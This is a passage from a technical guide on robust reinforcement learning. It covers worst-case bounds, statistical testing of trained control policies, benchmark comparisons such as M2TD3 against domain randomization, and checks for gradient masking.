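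Fitting a critic network creates a separate problem because it can undo the contraction. In an example with two states and zero rewards, the true values are zero. A critic with one weight w predicts w in one state and 2w in the other, starting from w = −1. At the nominal parameters, the next state is either one with probability ½. With γ = 0.9 and a least-squares fit over both states, each update multiplies w by 0.81, so the error shrinks toward zero. If an adversary chooses the next state instead, it always picks the one with the lower prediction, 2w, and each update multiplies w by 1.08. After 30 updates, the error is about ten times as large. The robust Bellman update still shrinks the largest error, but the fit then enlarges it by more.

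Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that this is why earlier guarantees either covered only finitely many states or needed restrictive assumptions. One such assumption is that no transition becomes more than 1/γ times as likely as it is under the nominal parameters. With γ = 0.99, that allows an increase of about 1%.

Their own method has no such limit and uses an uncertainty set made of mixtures of a few known simulators, for example with low, normal and high friction. The critic must be linear in fixed features. Apart from the critic's error, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε². The adversary can choose a new mixture in each state, so the set is rectangular and suits gusting wind better than a constant mass.

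Many deep methods are justified by results proved for the simpler setting. Kim and Sreenath prove that the problem behind RAPO has an optimal policy that uses neither memory nor randomness, but the proof assumes a rectangular uncertainty set and exact values. It does not cover their robots, which had neural-network policies and physical parameters that act in many states at once, so the evidence for RAPO is its test results.

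### Bounding the worst case from tests

We can bound a trained policy's worst-case return without knowing how it was trained, if we know how fast the return can change with the environment parameters. Given a Lipschitz constant L for the return, which limits its slope, testing the policy at one parameter setting also gives a lower bound on its return at nearby settings.

For k = 1 and c between 0.9 and 1.5, tests at a spacing of 0.1 need seven values of c. The lowest return is −1.290, at c = 1.5. The steepest slope in the range is 1.498, and no value of c is more than 0.05 from a test, so the worst-case return is at least

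−1.290 − 0.05 × 1.498 = −1.365.

The true worst case is −1.290. Using the tests on both sides of each gap improves the bound to −1.304 without more simulation, because a return that falls steeply after one test must rise again to reach its value at the next.

L is hard to find. The steepest slope between neighbouring tests is 1.221, which is below the true maximum, and in general the return could have a narrow dip that every test misses. There are proven upper bounds on L, but they can be very large. Wang and colleagues prove that the return changes by at most √(SA)/(1 − γ)² per unit change in the transition probabilities, for S states, A actions and costs of at most 1 per step. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, this bound is 200,000, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

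We also need to know how fast the transition probabilities change with the parameters. For environments where these probabilities are linear in the parameters, *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) bounds the change by a constant times the distance between the parameter settings. If a contact or a fall makes the return jump, L doesn't exist. The earlier error theorems for linearised samples have the same weakness.

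Fragile policies are also harder to certify. For k = 0.5 on the same range, L is 180. Keeping the bound within 0.05 of the lowest test result then takes 1,081 tests, compared with 10 for k = 1.

The number of tests grows even faster with the number of parameters. In the next table, every parameter has a range of 0.6 and its own constant of 1.498. The margin is the amount we must subtract from the lowest test result.

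| Parameters | Tests at spacing 0.1 | Margin | Tests for a margin of 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.075 | 7 |
| 2 | 49 | 0.150 | 169 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.225 | 6,859 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 0.375 | 28.6 million |
| 10 | 282 million | 0.749 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |

The last column grows faster because the errors from different parameters add up, so the grid has to become finer as well as larger. If episodes are random, each test only estimates the return, and the margin must also cover the sampling error. Seven tests are all correct with at least 95% confidence if each is correct with about 99.3% confidence.

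### What random tests can show

A statistical guarantee doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, and the number of episodes it needs doesn't grow with the number of parameters. To obtain one, we draw the parameters and starting state independently from a chosen distribution, run one episode for each draw, and count failures. If the true failure probability were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no failure in 299 draws would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if 299 draws produce no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 draws without a failure.

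This limits how often the policy fails under the chosen distribution, but not how badly it does in the worst case. Suppose failure means a return below −1.285 in the worked example. With k = 1 and c uniform between 0.9 and 1.5, the policy fails only above about c = 1.496, which has a probability of 0.6%. It has a 17% chance of passing all 299 tests, and if it did, the conclusion about its failure rate would be correct. But it always fails at c = 1.5, so if one machine in ten has that value, as in the earlier example, the failure rate in use is 10%.

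The engineer also has to fix the number of draws in advance. If they keep adjusting a policy and repeating the test, and each version's true failure rate is 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the first ten versions will pass. Parameters that an adversary found don't count towards the 299, because they are not independent draws from the distribution.

### Small gradients and failed searches

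A search can prove that a policy is fragile but not that it is robust. Any return the search finds is an upper bound on the worst-case return, whereas a guarantee needs a lower bound. For example, the earlier search that stopped at c = 0.9 showed only that the worst-case return was at most −1.009.

A small gradient has the same limitation. For k = 1, the gradient at c = 1 is zero, but to get a guarantee from this we would also need to know how fast the gradient can change. The second derivative never exceeds 6.48 in size between c = 0.9 and c = 1.5, so the return at c = 1.5 is at least −1 − ½ × 6.48 × 0.5² = −1.81. This bound is valid, but all its information about distant values of c comes from the limit on the second derivative, which we have to establish for the whole range.

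A guarantee for one parameter range doesn't extend to a wider one. The bound of −1.365 holds up to c = 1.5, but the same policy's return diverges above about c = 2.054.

### Changes outside the modelled parameters

All these guarantees assume that the real environment is one of those in the model. For instance, the −1.365 bound no longer holds if the motor strength b can fall to 0.6, as in the earlier example. To cover that case, an engineer would have to add b to the uncertainty set and repeat the tests.

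Some changes don't correspond to any value of the existing parameters. Suppose the policy with k = 1 receives each state one step late, and its first reading is the starting state, s = 1. Even at the nominal c = 1 and b = 1, the state then cycles through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 forever. The return is −6.68 instead of −1, and no test over c and b would have revealed the problem, because the simulator had no delay.

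## Testing a trained policy and recognising failure

Few of the proofs above cover a neural-network policy with uncertain physical parameters, so the case for its robustness rests mostly on tests. A sensible order runs from the least demanding test to the most demanding:

1. Measure the return at the nominal parameters.
2. Run the policy on a grid over the uncertainty set, and record the average and the lowest return.
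3. Attack it with a fresh adversary, one that played no part in its training.
4. Move the parameters beyond the training range until the policy fails.
5. Add changes that no parameter in the model represents, such as a delay.
6. Try the policy on the physical system, if there is one.

Engineers should settle this plan before they see any results. Herremans and colleagues, for example, varied the hopper's torso mass and friction because Pinto and colleagues had done so, which kept them from picking parameters that favoured their own method.

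The plan also needs a definition of failure, because a policy can complete its task and still behave unsafely. In a drawer-opening task from Chen and colleagues, a policy trained with randomization and a policy trained for safety both had a 99.6% success rate. But the randomized policy strained its joint limits more than allowed in every episode, while the safer policy stayed within the allowed amount in 84% of episodes.

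### Grids and fresh adversaries

A grid should include the ends of each range, where the worst case often lies. Zouitine and colleagues, in their work on sequences of static problems, list the worst settings of two masses for a humanoid robot that has to stand up. The spacing of the values suggests that the grid stops a tenth of the range short of each upper limit, at 14.41 instead of 16 for the torso. In all ten runs, the first worst setting had both masses at their highest grid values, so setting both to their actual upper limits may well be worse.

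Their training method alternates between training an ordinary policy and searching for the parameters that most hurt the current combination of policies. After one round, the worst setting was still the same corner in four of the ten runs, had moved to the lowest value of one mass in another four, and was elsewhere in the remaining two. This variation is another reason to repeat the search for every trained policy.

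The adversary used in training is a poor test because the policy has already adapted to it. A better test uses a new adversary that searches differently. Zouitine and colleagues used the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES and ran actual episodes rather than rely on a critic that takes c as an input, because they expected such a critic to generalise badly. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (2018) uses a gradient-free search too, to find values of simulator parameters such as friction that make the controller violate a safety condition.

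The fresh adversary needs tuning too, because a weak one makes any policy look robust. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tried a full grid of settings for its learned adversaries and reported the lowest return that any attack produced. Random samples of 7 to 56 settings never produced a stronger attack than the full grid, although the larger samples came close.

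### Beyond the training range and beyond the model

In the worked example, the policy with k = 1.2 is the most robust for c between 0.9 and 1.5. Its return falls from −1.088 at c = 1.5 to −1.168 at 1.6, −1.479 at 1.8 and −10 at 2.2. A single test just outside the range would miss the collapse, so it is better to keep increasing c until the policy fails and report the value at which it does.

Changes outside the model can reverse a ranking of policies. The next table shows results with each policy's observations delayed by one step, and the first reading again equal to the starting state.

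| Policy | Nominal return | Worst return, c from 0.9 to 1.5 | Return with a delay, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | −1.290 | −10.000 | −1.325 |
| k = 1 | −1.000 | −1.290 | −6.679 |
| k = 1.2 | −1.037 | −1.088 | Diverges |

The policy that performs best under changes in c fails completely with the delay, because its strong corrections are based on old information and push the state further away. The delay barely affects the policy that performs worst on the parameter test.

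Simulated robots are also sensitive to delays. When Chen and colleagues delayed a hopping robot's actions by 8 to 16 milliseconds, it lost about two-thirds of its score. The two humanoid walking policies with the highest returns under changed physics survived only about a quarter of episodes with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds.

Measurements from the real machine can show which of these tests matter. Chen and colleagues took an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and a command error of 0.020 radians from a two-armed robot's logs, then tested milder and harsher values in simulation. Trials on the real machine are usually few, so it helps to alternate the policies in random order, which makes a warm motor or a worn foot less likely to bias the comparison.

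### Seeds, episodes and the lowest average

Training runs with different random seeds produce different policies, and the episodes of a single policy have different returns. If A is the standard deviation between policies and B the standard deviation between episodes, the average over n runs with m episodes each has a standard error of

√(A²/n + B²/(nm)).

With a standard deviation of 400 between runs (A) and 500 between episodes within a run (B), ten runs of 30 episodes each give a standard error of 130. Using ten times as many episodes per run reduces it only to 127, while doubling the number of runs reduces it to 92.

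Tanabe and colleagues used ten training runs per method and 30 episodes per grid point, which is a reasonable minimum. If scores are roughly normal, ten runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between methods of about 1.3 times the standard deviation across runs. Five runs, as in the experiments of Chen and colleagues and of Herremans and colleagues, reliably detect only differences of about 2 standard deviations or more. With five runs, a bootstrap interval, which recomputes the average from runs drawn with replacement, is also typically about a third too narrow.

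As in the search for the worst parameters, the lowest of many noisy averages is usually too low, so it makes a policy look worse than it is. Suppose a policy's true return is 3,000 at every grid point, and episodes have a standard deviation of 500. On average, the lowest measured value then falls short of 3,000 by these amounts:

| Grid points | 5 episodes at each | 30 episodes at each |
|---|---|---|
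| 10 | 344 | 140 |
| 100 | 561 | 229 |
| 1,000 | 725 | 296 |

More training runs do not remove this bias, because it affects every run. It also lowers the scores of policies whose results vary widely between episodes more than those of steadier policies. The remedy is again to run fresh episodes at the lowest point, preferably several hundred, though the new estimate can be too optimistic about the worst case if another point on the grid is actually worse.

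The worst case should also be found for each training run before averaging across runs, since only one policy will control the robot. Suppose one run scores 100 with a light torso and 900 with a heavy one, and another run scores the reverse. Each run's worst case is 100, so the average worst case is 100. Averaging the runs' scores for each torso first gives 500 for both torsos, a worst case that neither policy achieves.

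A report should show every training run, including the failures. ARPL's results, for example, came from the best of 15 agents. If scores are roughly normal, the best of 15 scores about 1.7 standard deviations above the average through a combination of merit and luck, so its score is a poor guide to what one more run would produce.

### A fair comparison with randomization

Any adversarial method should have to beat plain domain randomization when both use the same base algorithm and the same number of simulated steps. Tanabe and colleagues trained both methods for 2, 4 or 5 million steps, depending on the number of parameters.

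The step count should include the adversary's own simulations. Zouitine and colleagues divided 4 or 5 million training steps among their sequence of policies. A search over 1,000 settings, with one 1,000-step episode at each, would add as many as a million more steps.

On a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, their method had an average worst-case score of 2.04 with a grid search and 1.88 with CMA-ES. Randomization scored 0.70. But they trained their policies with soft actor-critic and copied the other scores from Tanabe and colleagues' experiments with TD3 and DDPG. The comparison doesn't include randomization with soft actor-critic, so part of the gain may come from the base algorithm.

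A careful comparison of training methods reports both steps and hours, because the same number of steps can take different amounts of computing time. In Chen and colleagues' tests with a walking robot, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, while 1 million steps of soft actor-critic took 1.6 hours. They also ran methods that train against altered observations for about 5 million steps, following those methods' original settings.

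### Benchmarks

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, from Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), offers six simulated robot tasks with one to three uncertain parameters each, and a standard test grid. Its ranges come from the M2TD3 experiments. The suite's authors trained ten policies per method on five of the tasks, with 5 million steps each, and ran five episodes at every grid point. These are the worst-case returns:

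| Task | Parameter ranges, with nominal values in brackets | TD3 | Randomization | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass 0.1–3 (0.33), front leg masses 0.01–3 (0.04 and 0.06) | −124 | 20 | 2,323 |
| HalfCheetah | Friction 0.1–4 (0.4), torso mass 0.1–7 (6.36), thigh mass 0.1–3 (1.53) | −546 | 2,211 | 2,032 |
| Hopper | Friction 0.1–3 (1.00), torso mass 0.1–3 (3.53), thigh mass 0.1–4 (3.93) | 69 | 245 | 274 |
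| HumanoidStandup | Torso mass 0.1–16 (8.32), foot mass 0.1–5 (1.77), thigh mass 0.1–8 (4.53) | 64,577 | 64,887 | 71,901 |
| Walker | Friction 0.1–4 (0.7), torso mass 0.1–5 (3.53), thigh mass 0.1–6 (3.93) | 114 | 1,318 | 2,214 |

M2TD3 has the highest score in four of the five tasks, but its lead over randomization is clear only on Ant, where it is nearly ten standard errors. Its lead on Walker is 1.8 standard errors, and the difference in the other three tasks is less than one standard error in either direction. Randomization has the best average return in all five tasks.

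The same method can score very differently in different papers. M2TD3's worst-case return on the three-parameter Ant task was about 100 in the original paper and 2,323 in the suite's paper, although both used the same code. On Hopper, the two scores were close, at 284 and 274. A difference in simulator version or test grid might explain the Ant result, but rerunning a baseline is safer than copying its score.

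The suite omits several steps of the protocol. The Hopper's nominal torso mass lies outside the tested range, so the grid never measures nominal performance. The suite trains and tests the methods that vary parameters on the same ranges. Ant's leg mass can reach 75 times its nominal value, but the suite doesn't check whether any policy could walk well at that mass. The suite can also run a policy against a changing adversary, but the published test runs each policy only against its own training adversary, so those scores are weak evidence of which policy is more robust.

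Chen and colleagues' benchmark is broader, covering delays, sensor errors and changed camera images. In its main locomotion tests, gravity, body shape and motor strength range from 0.6 to 1.4 times their nominal values. The randomized policies were trained only between 0.9 and 1.1, so most of these settings fall outside their training range. But the main grid changes one factor at a time, and the headline scores are averages, so neither shows the worst combination. The benchmark does not search for the worst physical parameters or include M2TD3 among its methods.

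In a newer benchmark, *OmniPiano* (2026), simulated hands play the piano while gravity and the friction between fingertips and keys vary, either once per episode or at every step. Researchers can therefore use the same task to compare parameters that stay fixed within an episode with parameters that change during it.

### Gradient masking

A policy can withstand a gradient-based attack because it is robust or because the gradients are useless. The second case is gradient masking, which *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines as a defence that makes a model's gradients less useful to an attacker, intentionally or not. The gradients may be missing or wrong, depend on random noise, or be far too small or too large. The model often remains vulnerable to attacks that do not use gradients.

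Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how badly useless gradients can mislead researchers who test a defence. They designed attacks to get around this problem and broke six image-classifier defences published at a leading conference completely and one partly.

The same thing could happen with parameters in the worked example. The earlier gradient search against the policy with k = 1 went from c = 1.2 to the true worst case at 1.5. If it had used the gradient of a critic that predicts −1.1 at every c, that gradient would have been zero and the search would have stayed at 1.2, with a return of −1.037 instead of −1.290.

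Comparing policies by their gradients can rank them wrongly, even when the gradients are correct. At c = 1, the policy with k = 1 has a smaller gradient than the policy with k = 1.2, but it performs worse in the worst case.

The clear cases of masking come from image classifiers. The closest evidence in reinforcement learning is from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), which tested attacks on observations. A defended hopping policy scored 3,523 without an attack, 3,080 with random noise, and 3,666 under an attack that followed the critic's gradient. The gradient attack was therefore less effective than random noise, although the strongest attack cut the policy's score to 1,403.

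The defence may not be the cause, however, because an undefended walking policy showed the same pattern. It scored 4,620 without an attack, 4,589 under the critic attack and 914 under the strongest attack. No clear case involving masses or friction seems to have been reported, possibly only because few researchers have looked for one.

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) ran five standard checks for masking on an image classifier. Most of them have an equivalent for parameters:

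| Healthy sign | Classifier's result | Equivalent for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Many gradient steps do more damage than one | Accuracy of 77% after one step, 45% after 40 | A longer search finds a lower return |
| The model's own gradients work better than another model's | Accuracy of 45% against 70% | The search beats the worst parameters found for another policy |
| Random search finds nothing new | No success in 100,000 draws per image | Random parameters give no lower return |
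| Larger changes do more damage | Accuracy falls from 45% to 8% | A wider set never raises the lowest return found |
| Unlimited changes always succeed | Accuracy of 0% | No exact equivalent, since some parameters may be harmless at any value |

A defence can pass all five checks without being robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network and passes the checklist. When the attacker averaged the gradient over several draws of the noise, the defence made the classifier less robust. An attack on a policy with random actions needs the same averaging.

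The most direct check for masking is to run a gradient search and a gradient-free search on the same policy with equal numbers of simulations. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) made the same comparison on adversarially trained image classifiers. The two searches found similarly damaging changes for most images, so there was little sign of masking. With up to three physical parameters, a fine grid can replace the gradient-free search.

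### From symptom to cause

Some warning signs have harmless explanations. For example, an adversary that always picks the same corner of the parameter range may have found the true worst case, because in many tasks the return falls steadily towards one corner. With three parameters there are only eight corners, so running the policy at all of them to compare returns takes little time.

A disagreement between critic and simulation is more serious, because it can lead max-min training to the wrong parameters.

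| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary always picks the same corner | The return falls towards it, the parameters have mismatched units, or the search is stuck | Test every corner and some random interior points, then rescale the parameters and restart the search |
| Returns oscillate during training | The policy and the adversary are chasing each other | Plot the chosen parameters over time. If they jump between distant values, take smaller policy steps or keep several candidates |
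| The worst case is good but the nominal return is poor | The uncertainty set is too wide, or the policy needs more training | Retrain on a narrower set, and compare with a nominal policy trained for the same number of steps |
| The critic and the simulation disagree | The critic has too little data at those parameters, or its slope is wrong | Compare its ranking of several parameter values with real episodes, then add evenly spread training data |
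| Robustness ends at the edge of the training range | The policy has specialised to the range, or the task becomes impossible beyond it | Train a second policy just outside the range. If it succeeds, widen the range |
| Random search finds worse parameters than the gradient adversary | The gradients are uninformative, or the search is in a local minimum | Compare the gradients with finite differences, and restart from the worst random points |
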